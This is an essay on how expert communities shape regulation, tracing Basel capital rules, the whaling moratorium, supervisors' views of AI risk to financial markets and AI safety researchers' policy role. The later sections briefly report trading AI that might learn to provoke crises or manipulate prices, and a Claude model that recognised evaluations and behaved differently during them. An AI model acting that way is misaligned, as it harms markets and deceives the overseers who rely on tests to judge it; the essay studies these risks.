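Basel II did not cause most of the bad lending, because the European Union had applied it only since 2007 and most American banks were still under older rules. The older rules encouraged banks to turn loans into securities and already allowed them to use models for trading. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence that the committee's judgement was poor than that Basel II was a cause.

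### Whether public anger produced stronger rules

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, presidents and prime ministers took up capital rules. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, told the committee to write stricter standards by the end of 2010. The committee published far-reaching proposals in December 2009. The IIF's managing director complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda", which is what Culpepper's theory would predict. The committee and many of its experts were the same as before, so the change in public attention is a plausible reason for the change in direction. But the crisis had also given the experts new evidence, and nobody can fully separate the two effects.

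During 2010 the economy began to recover, and work on the details returned to the committee's private working groups. The IIF estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1 percent by 2015 and destroy more than nine million jobs. The committee's own study with another international body estimated the loss at 0.38 percent of output over five years. A month later the regulators nevertheless chose a modest increase.

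The resulting agreement, Basel III, raised the minimum for the best kind of capital from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. These changes did not take full effect until 2019. The agreement also introduced a leverage ratio, a limit that ignores risk weights. The committee set it at 3 percent, so a bank could still own assets worth 33 times its capital. Economists at the Bank of England thought the capital ratio should be at least twice as high.

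Lall calls this a failure, which is defensible given what the reformers had wanted. But the minimum plus buffer was three and a half times as high as under the earlier rules, and the definition of capital was stricter. Commain (2022) points out that Basel III also introduced demanding new tools that the financial industry had strongly opposed. Public anger seems to have put those tools on the agenda, but the banks had more success weakening and delaying them once fewer people were watching.

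The committee dealt with banks' own models only in December 2017. It decided that a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models could not fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives 100, a bank whose models give 50 must use 72.5. Banks can still use their own models, but the rule limits how much they benefit from them.

Governments have been slow to apply this last part. In July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements at large banks by about 16 percent. The banks ran television advertisements warning of more expensive mortgages and less credit for small businesses, much as the German banks had done. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version that would raise requirements by 9 percent for the largest banks,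 but regulators had not adopted any version by the end of 2025. The European Union applied most of the package from January 2025 but postponed the part on trading to 2027. Britain also postponed its start to 2027. Each delay made it easier for other governments to argue that their banks would suffer if they went first.

Mann (2025) raises a deeper objection in *The Transformation of Financial Regulation*, arguing that the rules adopted since the crisis share more with the ideas behind deregulation than with those of the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s. Regulators still mainly adjust banks' incentives through capital ratios. If she is right, public anger changed the required ratios much more than how experts thought about the problem.

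### Who can correct the experts

Legislatures usually have to approve the committee's standards in some form, but Lall thinks the subject is too technical for them to judge the details. The committee also published drafts of Basel II for public comment, but it had already made the main decision by the time small banks replied. Open consultation is of little use to people who don't know their interests are at stake until the draft appears.

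Countries outside the committee had even less influence. Jones describes how a small group set standards in private and many developing countries then adopted them. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* calls the committee's institutional structure flawed. In 2009 the committee admitted China, India, Brazil and other large economies, which gave more governments a vote but did little for smaller countries or for the public.

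Culpepper puts more faith in journalists. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he describes the media as democracy's self-correcting mechanism, because politicians respond to voters only when they think voters are paying attention. But reporters cover what they expect people to read, and that seldom includes risk weights until a bank fails. In an interview with ECPS, a research centre on populism, he compares scandals to earthquakes that suddenly make obscure issues important. Reform still depends on people who have a workable proposal ready and can turn public outrage into rules.

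Populist politicians offer another kind of correction by attacking experts in general. Culpepper expects these attacks to weaken business, because much of its quiet influence depends on deference to expertise. They would also weaken a supervisor who tells a government that its banks need more capital.

Lall recommends keeping supervisors at a distance from the industry and giving everyone the same information at each stage. Oatley proposes that governments agree only on broad principles and write the detailed rules at home, where they could correct mistakes faster. National rules could give voters more control, but they would also let each government favour its own banks, which American banks complained about in the 1980s.

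Keeping a distance from the industry also has a drawback, because supervisors need to know how banks measure risk. They can depend less on banks by using measures that outsiders can check. A bank's own model may contain thousands of assumptions that only its staff understand, but a journalist or a rival bank can use its published accounts to compare its capital with its total assets (the leverage ratio). The IIF rightly called this ratio a "blunt instrument", since it treats a government bond and a risky loan alike. But it would have shown, before the losses came, that a bank reporting 10 percent capital had capital worth only 2 percent of its total assets.

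## Whaling: scientists overruled first by industry and then by public campaigns

Low public attention helped banks get the capital rules they wanted, and in the 1950s it helped whaling companies in the same way. Millions of people later came to care about whales, but governments still often ignored whale scientists' advice. In *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, M. J. Peterson (1992) describes three groups that competed for influence: the industry's managers, environmentalists, and an epistemic community of cetologists, the biologists who study whales. Peterson concludes that the cetologists shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The managers had more influence before then, and the environmentalists had more afterwards.

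### A catch limit measured in oil

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) comes from a 1946 treaty meant both to conserve whales and to allow the "orderly development of the whaling industry". The treaty requires the commission to base its rules on scientific findings, and in 1950 the commission set up a Scientific Committee. From 1949 to 1970 the American commissioners were trained cetologists, so experts had good access to the commission but much less control over its decisions. *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, by the commission's secretary (Gambell 1993), explains that changing a rule took three-quarters of the votes, and any government could then exempt itself by objecting within 90 days.

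The most important rule limited the yearly Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units".

| Species | Whales in one unit | Catch allowed if fleets killed only this species |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 16,000 |
| Fin | 2 | 32,000 |
| Humpback | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Sei | 6 | 96,000 |

Whaling companies had invented the unit in the 1930s, when they agreed to produce less oil to keep its price up. It worked for that purpose because a blue whale gives about as much oil as two fin whales. But it was a dangerous way to protect whales, because fleets could fill the limit with any mix of species, however rare one had become.

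Suppose a fleet finds 30 fin whales and one blue whale in a week, which count as 15 units and one unit. If it could hunt only blue whales, one unit a week would not pay for the fuel, so the fleet would go home and the last blue whales would survive. But income from the fin whales covers the voyage, so the boats are already there when the blue whale surfaces, and the gunner can fill a unit with one chase instead of two.

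The treaty did not let the commission divide the catch limit between countries or ships, so the fleets raced each other until they reached the total and the season closed. Gunners also earned bonuses for oil, which encouraged them to pick the largest animals, especially pregnant blue whales, according to Holt in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*. Humane Society International, a campaign group, reports that whalers are now believed to have killed 60 percent of the remaining Antarctic blue whales in the 1962–63 season.

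### Warnings without numbers

The first catch limit was little more than a guess. Andresen (1993) reports in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* that one of the three scientists behind it recalled that the other two liked 16,000 because it looked more reliable than 15,000 or 20,000. Governments adopted the figure unchanged, so following expert advice did not guarantee a good policy.

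In 1957 scientists from France, Japan, Norway and Britain warned that fleets were killing a dangerously high number of fin whales. Three of those countries had Antarctic whaling fleets, which made the warning more credible. But the scientists did not propose a lower catch, and their Dutch colleagues thought the evidence was too weak to recommend anything. The scientists also wanted to see each factory ship's catch. A statistics bureau in Norway had these figures, but the scientists did not get them because they were commercially sensitive.

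When the commission tried to keep its Antarctic limit at 14,500 units in 1958, all five Antarctic whaling nations objected and the limit went back to 15,000. Norway and the Netherlands left the following year in a dispute over national shares, and the commission set no limit for the next two seasons.

Few people outside the industry seem to have minded. Peterson's evidence is that the United States Air Force helped Iceland kill schools of orcas in the 1950s and still used whales for target practice in the mid-1960s. This is anecdotal, but the air force evidently did not expect an outcry.

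### The outside experts and the delay

In 1961 the commission asked three experts from countries that did not send whaling fleets to the Antarctic for an independent assessment. They were Douglas Chapman of the United States, K. R. Allen of New Zealand and Sidney Holt of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). John Gulland of Britain joined them later. They applied mathematical methods from fisheries to the catch records to estimate the number of whales and how many could be killed each year without reducing the population.

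The commission acted on some of the scientists' numbers. In 1963 it protected humpbacks south of the equator and blue whales in most of the Antarctic, and promised to bring the overall limit into line with the science by 1964. But the whaling countries refused to accept such a large cut, and the other members would not vote for a limit far above the scientists' figure. A special meeting in May 1965 ended the deadlock by spreading the cut over three years. The limit fell from 10,000 units in 1963–64 to 4,500 in 1965–66, according to a treaty compendium from the Marine Mammal Commission.

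Companies had a reason to delay because they had ships to pay for. Holt describes another reason, which the mathematician Colin Clark worked out in the 1970s. Suppose a population of whales is worth $100 million and grows by 4 percent a year. A company could take $4 million worth every year forever. If it killed them all and invested the money at 10 percent, it would earn $10 million a year. In practice the last whales cost too much to find, but the incentive to kill too many remains. Holt therefore calls commercial whaling "mining". This is a problem for Haas's theory that experts help governments discover their interests, because the whaling companies could accept everything the scientists told them about whales and still prefer to ignore the advice.

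In 1967, 21 years after the treaty, the commission finally set a limit below what scientists thought the whales could sustain. To press for this, the Scientific Committee's chair had threatened to resign and the FAO had threatened to stop cooperating. But Andresen thinks it was at least as important that the fleets could no longer find enough whales to fill their quotas. By the end of the decade only Japan and the Soviet Union still whaled in the Antarctic. So the period in which Peterson finds the experts most influential began when whaling nations had much less to lose by following their advice.

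### The call for a moratorium

In 1972 the United Nations environment conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. According to Goodman's *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (2017), the committee agreed by consensus that science could not justify a ban covering every whale population. Goodman has served on Japan's delegation, but he cites the committee's own report.

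The commission rejected the moratorium. It had just replaced the blue whale unit with separate limits for each species, and in 1974 it adopted a procedure that set a limit for each population. A population can grow faster after hunting has reduced it, probably because the survivors have more food, mature earlier and have more calves. The maximum sustainable yield is the largest catch that this growth can replace every year.

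| Size of the population | Commercial catch allowed |
|---|---|
| At or above the size that gives the maximum yield | up to 90 percent of that yield |
| Up to 10 percent below that size | progressively less |
| More than 10 percent below that size | none |

The scientists' greatest success came when the commission adopted the procedure, but it did so partly in response to calls for a moratorium, so this was not a case of quiet influence.

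The procedure required better data than the scientists had. Suppose a population gives its maximum yield of 200 whales a year when it has 6,000 members. At that size, whalers could take 180 a year. If scientists lowered their estimate from 6,000 to 5,400, the limit would fall to almost nothing, although the number of whales had not changed. Real errors were much larger. In 1982 most of the Scientific Committee concluded that earlier estimates of the Bryde's whales off Peru were two to six times too high, and recommended no catch. A minority recommended 340. By then the committee could hardly agree on a limit for any population still being hunted.

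### The vote in Brighton

Meanwhile, whales had become perhaps the environmental movement's most important symbol. Five outside organisations sent observers to the commission's 1965 meeting, and about 50 did so in a typical year in the 1980s. In August 1982, 66 American senators signed a letter to the commerce secretary about whaling. These are signs of organised pressure and political attention, but polls would be better evidence of public opinion. Andresen adds that a country without a whaling industry could oppose whaling without giving anything up, and look green for doing so.

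Any country could join the commission. It had about 15 members for most of its first 30 years and 41 by 1983. Andresen attributes most of the increase to lobbying by environmental groups that needed a three-quarters majority. Many of the new members had never hunted whales commercially, and 13 of them had not paid their fees by the end of the 1980s.

In July 1982, in Brighton, the commission adopted a proposal from the Seychelles to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast and would have failed if two supporters had voted against it.

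The Scientific Committee had not recommended the moratorium. The FAO's observer said there seemed to be no scientific justification for one, and Switzerland abstained partly because it doubted the proposal met the treaty's requirement for scientific findings. American congressional staff argued that the data had become too poor to justify hunting, in a report included in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982). The two sides disagreed largely about which of them had to prove its case. Because the committee was so divided, the commission had no clear scientific recommendation to overrule in 1982, unlike in the early 1960s, when it overruled one.

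But delegates were not following the science closely either. In return for the moratorium, its supporters gave the whaling countries generous limits for 1983. The limit for minke whales in the southern hemisphere was 7,072, nearly three times the number delegates had provisionally approved three days earlier.

Scientists also took part in the campaign. Holt, one of the three outside experts in 1961, later represented the Seychelles and led a small group of scientists with close ties to environmental groups. Andresen thinks they succeeded by mixing scientific and political roles.

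Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the decision, so it did not bind them. But under American law, if the government found that a country was undermining the commission, it had to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half, and the president could block imports of its fish. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection if the United States withheld these sanctions and let it take 400 sperm whales in each of two seasons. Japan stopped commercial whaling in 1988. Peterson and Andresen both give American pressure a central role, so public opinion had much of its effect through the American government.

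### Why the committee's chair resigned

The 1982 decision required the commission to reconsider the zero limits by 1990, using the best scientific advice. The Scientific Committee spent about eight years on a new method, the Revised Management Procedure. It needed only counts of whales and records of past catches. Scientists tested five candidates in computer simulations and chose one by Justin Cooke. Its basic rule was

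catch limit = 3 × r × (D − 0.5) × N

where N is the number of whales, D is that number as a share of the population before hunting, and r is the largest share that hunters can take each year without reducing the population. If D is 0.5 or less, the limit is zero. For 10,000 whales at 80 percent of their original number, with r at 2 percent, the limit would be 3 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 10,000 = 180. Scientists would calculate a range of limits to allow for uncertainty and use the middle one. The commission later asked for more caution and raised the cut-off from 50 to 54 percent.

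In May 1993, at a meeting in Kyoto, the commission declined to adopt the finished procedure, and Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, then resigned as chair. He wrote that the commission had treated unanimous advice "with contempt", according to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. He pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium, because governments still had to settle how to inspect whaling ships and whether people could kill whales humanely. A reader replied in The Independent's *Politics and science in the whaling debate* that nobody outside the committee had yet shown that its simulations were right. That objection would have been a good reason to ask for an outside review.

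The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial limit. It insisted on an inspection system first, which was reasonable because international observers had started work only in 1972, and whaling countries had nominated them and exchanged them with each other. But better inspection would not have satisfied every government. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* states that Britain opposes all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal peoples, so a healthy whale population would not change its vote. In 1997 the commission told its scientists not to apply the procedure to southern minke whales unless it asked them to. This is much stronger evidence that a moral rule had replaced expert advice than the 1982 vote is.

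### Whether the campaigns saved the whales

Southern humpbacks have recovered well. The International Whaling Commission reported in 2016 that there were about 97,000, roughly 70 percent of their number before whaling. The Los Angeles Times' *Grim Report Notes Severely Depleted Whale Populations* cites an earlier survey that found only 4,047, but that survey left out much of their habitat, so comparing the two figures would exaggerate the recovery.

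The commission protected humpbacks in 1963 on the outside experts' recommendation, nine years before the Stockholm conference, so humpbacks are a poor example of campaigners succeeding where experts had failed. The experts' failure was that they did not get this protection earlier, when many more humpbacks were left.

The moratorium made more difference to the whales still being hunted in 1982, when the commission allowed a commercial catch of about 14,000. More than half of these were southern minkes, which even the Seychelles' delegate said were in no danger of extinction. The moratorium prevented many minke deaths, but the species would probably have survived without it. The case for a moratorium was stronger where scientists' estimates had been badly wrong, as they were off Peru. A catch limit of zero is safe even if scientists have miscounted, and it is harder to cheat on than a higher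 limit.

Andresen, who warns that he may be biased because he is Norwegian, thinks that small catches of some species could have continued under the rules of the 1970s. A later chapter, *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), says the environmental movement "hijacked" the commission. That word is too harsh for 1982, when the scientists had no workable alternative, but fairer for 1993, when they did. People may reasonably think that killing whales is wrong however many there are, but the treaty does not give that as a reason for setting limits.

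The three-quarters rule, which once protected the whaling countries, now protects the moratorium because any catch limit above zero needs that majority. At the commission's meeting in Hobart in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution, co-sponsored by St Lucia, on the "sustainable use" of whales that could have led back to commercial hunting. Both countries had voted for the moratorium in 1982. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that the resolution was withdrawn on the last day. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed too, as it had at several earlier meetings. Japan, which left the commission in 2019, still hunts whales commercially, as do Norway and Iceland.

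The scientists have kept their access but changed much of what they study. Attendance at the Scientific Committee's meetings grew from 29 scientists in 1976 to 202 in 2004, and the scientists now spend much of their time on threats to whales such as fishing nets and collisions with ships. Goodman considers this a departure from the committee's proper job. But the delegates in Hobart approved a resolution on ship collisions, a subject on which supporters and opponents of whaling largely agree.

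## Financial supervisors and AI in markets: a technical structural risk

Central banks and financial regulators, unlike whale scientists, can write many rules themselves, as they did for bank capital. Since late 2024 several of them have warned that AI could make financial markets less stable. Few voters are likely to have heard of the problem, so the response to it will test whether experts who hold office can deal with a danger before it does damage.

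Four bodies have published most of the warnings. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities but can't bind them. The Bank of England, through its Financial Policy Committee, looks for threats to the whole British financial system. The other two are the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use for joint research.

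### How AI could destabilise markets

The supervisors are worried about a structural risk, in which interactions among many AI systems and firms cause harm even if each system does what its owner intended. They describe three main ways this could happen.

One risk is that many firms use similar models, trained on the same data or bought from the same few suppliers, and therefore trade alike. They may all react to bad news by selling. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that this is most dangerous when firms have invested borrowed money, since falling prices can force them to sell. Each firm may also ignore how its own sales affect the price.

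Suppose some funds use a model that sells £4 million of a bond for every 1 percent fall in its price, and every £100 million of sales lowers the price by another 1 percent. Bad news then takes 2 percent off the price. If ten funds use the model, they sell 10 × 2 × £4 million = £80 million, which lowers the price by a further 0.8 percent. That triggers another £32 million of sales and a fall of 0.32 percent. Each fall is 40 percent as large as the one before, so together they come to

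total fall = 2% ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 3.3%

| Funds using the model | Each fall as a share of the one before | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 40% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 80% | 10% |

Going from ten funds to twenty triples the total fall. In a real market, other investors would eventually buy because the bond looked cheap, but the example shows why a supervisor would want to know how many firms use similar models.

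AI could also make markets steadier. The Bank of England notes that better risk management might mean fewer firms have to sell positions quickly, and that fund managers could use AI to give clients more varied portfolios. Supervisors can explain how AI might cause herding, but they don't know whether, on balance, it will.

Another danger is that many firms come to depend on the same few suppliers. Most financial firms can't afford to build the largest models, so they use a technology company's models, often through its cloud service. If one of these services failed, many banks might be unable to make payments. A flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted some banking and payment services in July 2024. An error inside a widely used model could be harder to notice, and many banks might underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply for years, much as they did before 2008.

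Speed is the third concern. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as placing a trade or moving a deposit. In the bond example, if people had to approve the trades, each round of selling might take hours, which would give buyers time to appear. Agents could finish every round before a supervisor noticed the first. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that as firms use more agents, people can't realistically monitor the agents' decisions in real time.

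Agents might also learn to behave badly without being told to. The Bank of England suggests that a trading model could learn that it earns more during a crisis and act to make one more likely. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* that a Wharton School simulation found AI programs could come to manipulate prices by repeatedly responding to each other's trades, even without communicating.

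### What supervisors can and can't measure

The evidence for correlated trading is still thin. According to the Bank of England, the IMF's main report on the subject, from October 2024, found that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI. When the IMF asked market participants and others about the risks of generative AI, they mentioned herding and market concentration most often. But firms may not use the inventions they patent, and the herding that respondents fear may not happen.

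The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey financial firms every two years. In the 2026 survey, 86 percent of firms had adopted AI (Jakubowski, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, 2026). Eighty percent of firms that completed the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2 percent gave agents broad autonomy (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

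Trading is one of the areas where firms are most cautious. Fewer than a tenth of surveyed firms expected to let agents execute trades in the coming year, and 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own. The survey is small, with about 100 complete responses, and relies on firms' descriptions of their own practices. Even so, it suggests that autonomous agents could not yet cause much herding.

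Dependence on suppliers is much easier to document. In the same survey, outside companies provided 53 percent of the AI systems firms considered most important. Three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own safety assurances.

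Other countries have similar gaps in their data. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey that 28 member authorities answered. Fewer than half collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Only a few asked firms about herding. Even simple counts were hard to compare, because some firms that had bought a model and modified it described it as their own, while others did not.

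The board proposed indicators for each risk and was frank about what they would miss.

| Risk | Proposed indicators | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Similar trading | how many firms use each common model or data source; statistical links between AI use and price swings | any direct measure of how models interact |
| Shared suppliers | share of AI applications from outside companies; number of critical services that depend on one supplier | a reliable way to judge which services are critical |
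| Automated decisions | how much firms' systems decide without a person | frequent data, since authorities collect it once a year at most |

The board wrote that there was "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes. It had said in 2017 that this risk was difficult to monitor, and eight more years of study had not produced a direct measure.

ChatGPT outages give researchers partial, indirect evidence of how investors' use of AI affects markets. The Financial Stability Board cites work by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that the outages were associated with changes in trading volume and in how much prices varied. This suggests that enough investors use ChatGPT to affect the market, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes them buy or sell together.

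Simulation is another way to study events that have not happened yet. In June 2026 the BIS, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank launched a project in which AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. BIS's *Project Logos* describes plans to compare the agents with programs that follow fixed rules, look for what makes the agents act alike, test whether they make a crisis worse, and try ways of changing their behaviour. The results could be useful, but they will depend heavily on how the researchers design the market, which they can't check against a real one full of AI agents.

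### Binding rules for suppliers, voluntary advice on trading

Britain has made binding rules for companies that supply financial firms, but by April 2026 the Treasury, which alone could decide which companies they covered, had not named any. The Financial Policy Committee advised in 2021 that extra measures were probably needed because so many financial firms relied on the same few suppliers. Parliament created the necessary powers in 2023, and regulators published the detailed rules in November 2024.

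Members of Parliament complained about the delay. "I simply cannot understand why this is taking so long," said Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). That July the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). Three regulators now oversee them jointly. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

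In this case an expert committee's advice became law, although it took five years to affect any company. The committee was originally worried about outsourcing in general rather than AI, and it gave its advice before ChatGPT existed. How much the MPs' complaints mattered is unclear, because Treasury officials were already gathering evidence in late 2025.

Supervisors have not introduced comparable rules for AI trading, although existing rules apply to it, including bans on market manipulation and the Bank of England's 2023 principles on managing the risks of models. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach and asked them to run stress tests designed for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). A stress test checks whether firms would survive a hypothetical crisis.

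Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden 2026). She wrote that the Bank was analysing AI scenarios, adding some to its cyber and operational tests, and working with foreign colleagues to simulate herding, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test. None of this work yet requires firms to trade differently.

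International bodies have been equally cautious. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board proposed twelve practices for financial firms, on matters such as board oversight, testing and reliance on suppliers. The practices are not binding, and the Board stated that they were "not intended to establish an international standard".

Breeden went further in a speech that month, saying "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026) notes that the Bank was also researching "kill switches" to stop trading agents. By November the Financial Policy Committee was asking for safeguards to keep pace with the authority firms give to agents, but it had not said what they must be.

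### Why supervisors have mostly studied the problem

Supervisors have most of what an epistemic community needs. They share a professional commitment to financial stability, they use the same methods, and their reports explain the risk in nearly the same way. But the reports are not fully independent. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, and the Bank is a partner in the BIS simulation.

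Financial supervisors are less clearly united on what to do. Authorities interviewed by the Financial Stability Board preferred to keep rules that treat all technologies alike, and planned to write AI-specific rules only if necessary. Supervisors mainly agree on collecting more data. No supervisor can say how much a limit on trading agents would reduce a market fall, whereas the ozone modellers could compare the effects of proposed controls.

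Caution may be the right response, because the Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited, and a rule written now could easily target the wrong behaviour. Supervisors also have more immediate problems. *'Not everybody always wins'* (Dina, 2026) reports that by October 2026 companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt that year, and Bailey was warning that the AI boom could lead to market shocks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says AI developments are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat.

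Industry preferences are another possible explanation. Breeden's letter says firms had specifically welcomed the Bank's flexible approach, and describes round tables, a consortium and a task force through which the Bank consults them. An industry association, GFMA (2026), also welcomed the chance to comment on the twelve practices. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict both this close contact and rules that business likes. But supervisors need some of this contact, as they do when setting bank capital rules, and both sides could favour flexible rules for good reasons. To show that the industry influenced the rules, a researcher would have to compare drafts with the industry's requests, as Lall did for Basel II.

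Elected politicians have also told supervisors to consider economic growth. The Financial Policy Committee has a secondary duty to support the government's economic policy, and in its 2025 report it stressed the benefits of AI as well as the dangers. A supervisor who restricted a new technology without evidence of harm could expect complaints from both ministers and banks.

There is little sign that the public has pushed in either direction. The Treasury Committee's inquiry received 84 written submissions and letters from six AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). This shows interest from politicians and organised groups rather than the public. Much of the coverage has been in trade publications for insurers and derivatives traders.

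Comparing suppliers with trading helps a little in choosing between these explanations. The same supervisors got binding rules for suppliers, so low public attention did not make action impossible. They had better evidence about suppliers, because they could count how many firms used each one and point to actual failures. But the supplier rules also fall mainly on technology companies, whereas limits on trading agents would fall on banks and investment funds, which supervisors consult constantly. Either difference could explain why supervisors acted on one risk and not the other.

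The explanations will be easier to tell apart if more firms let AI agents trade. If supervisors were only waiting for evidence, they will probably respond by setting binding limits or running a dedicated stress test. If they issue more voluntary guidance instead, industry influence or the pressure for growth will look more important. Supervisors may learn of the increase late, however, because at its current pace the British survey will not appear again until 2028.

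## AI safety experts and governments, 2023 to 2026

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could do large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, escaping its developers' control, or gradually taking over decisions that people make now. Unlike financial supervisors, who could already write rules when they began to worry about AI, these researchers had to find officials who would listen. Since 2023, governments have consulted them, hired some of them and created institutes for their work. It is less clear how much policy they have changed, or whether they agree enough to count as an epistemic community.

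### What AI safety experts agree on

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied Haas's idea to AI researchers before most politicians took an interest in them. It concluded that the researchers had access to decision-makers in companies and governments and were fairly sure of some of their aims. But it noted doubts about whether experts on military AI agreed with one another enough to match the influence of the strategists behind the 1972 missile defence treaty. The same doubt applies to AI safety in general.

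Shared normative beliefs are the easiest of Haas's four elements to find. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

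Some of this agreement comes from social ties. In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the field, based on observing its online forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found a close-knit community with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly). Its members relied heavily on trust and reputation, had a lot of influence on policy for such a small group, and risked all thinking alike. Cross would expect such close ties to increase the group's influence, but the ties also make it harder to tell whether members agree because of the evidence or because they know each other.

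The experts agree much less about causes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries in three rounds, showing them each other's answers and reasons so they could reconsider. Each could pick up to three of 24 risks as their main concerns. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5 percent and deliberate disinformation with 22.1 percent. These risks have different causes and need different policies.

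AI researchers also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a question about extinction or similar disempowerment that a survey had asked 1,321 researchers. The researchers' estimates varied far more than the models' did. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classes about 40 percent of the root disagreements over existential risk as differences in causal models, and only about 19 percent as differences over facts. If that is right, better data may not bring the two sides together, because they would interpret it differently. Ozone scientists disagreed about how much ozone would disappear, but they all accepted the same chemical explanation.

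The experts come closer to sharing notions of validity. Most accept tests of what a model can do, called evaluations, as the main source of evidence, and they are open about the tests' flaws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls AI evaluation an immature field. One problem is that some models can now recognise a test and behave differently during it. The testing company Apollo Research noticed this in one of Anthropic's Claude models and concluded that its results could not reliably show whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it pursued the goals its developers intended. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to give up claims that their evidence no longer supported, and Apollo's conclusion is a small example of this.

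A shared policy aim is harder to find. The Singapore contributors agreed on what to research and described the result as "not a policy document". In the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge recommended a system centred on the United Nations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from prematurely building AI far more capable than people, but several companies whose staff helped write the Singapore document are racing to build it.

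Saeri's survey shows how experts can seem to agree on policy when they do not. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, with and without "pragmatic" precautions.

| Risk | Nothing new done | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
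| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel evidently thought policy could help. But the survey did not specify the precautions, so two experts could give the same answer while imagining opposite policies. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

AI safety experts therefore look like an epistemic community for one fairly narrow purpose, getting governments to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. On larger questions, such as whether to slow AI down, they are closer to a profession, which is how Haas classified economists.

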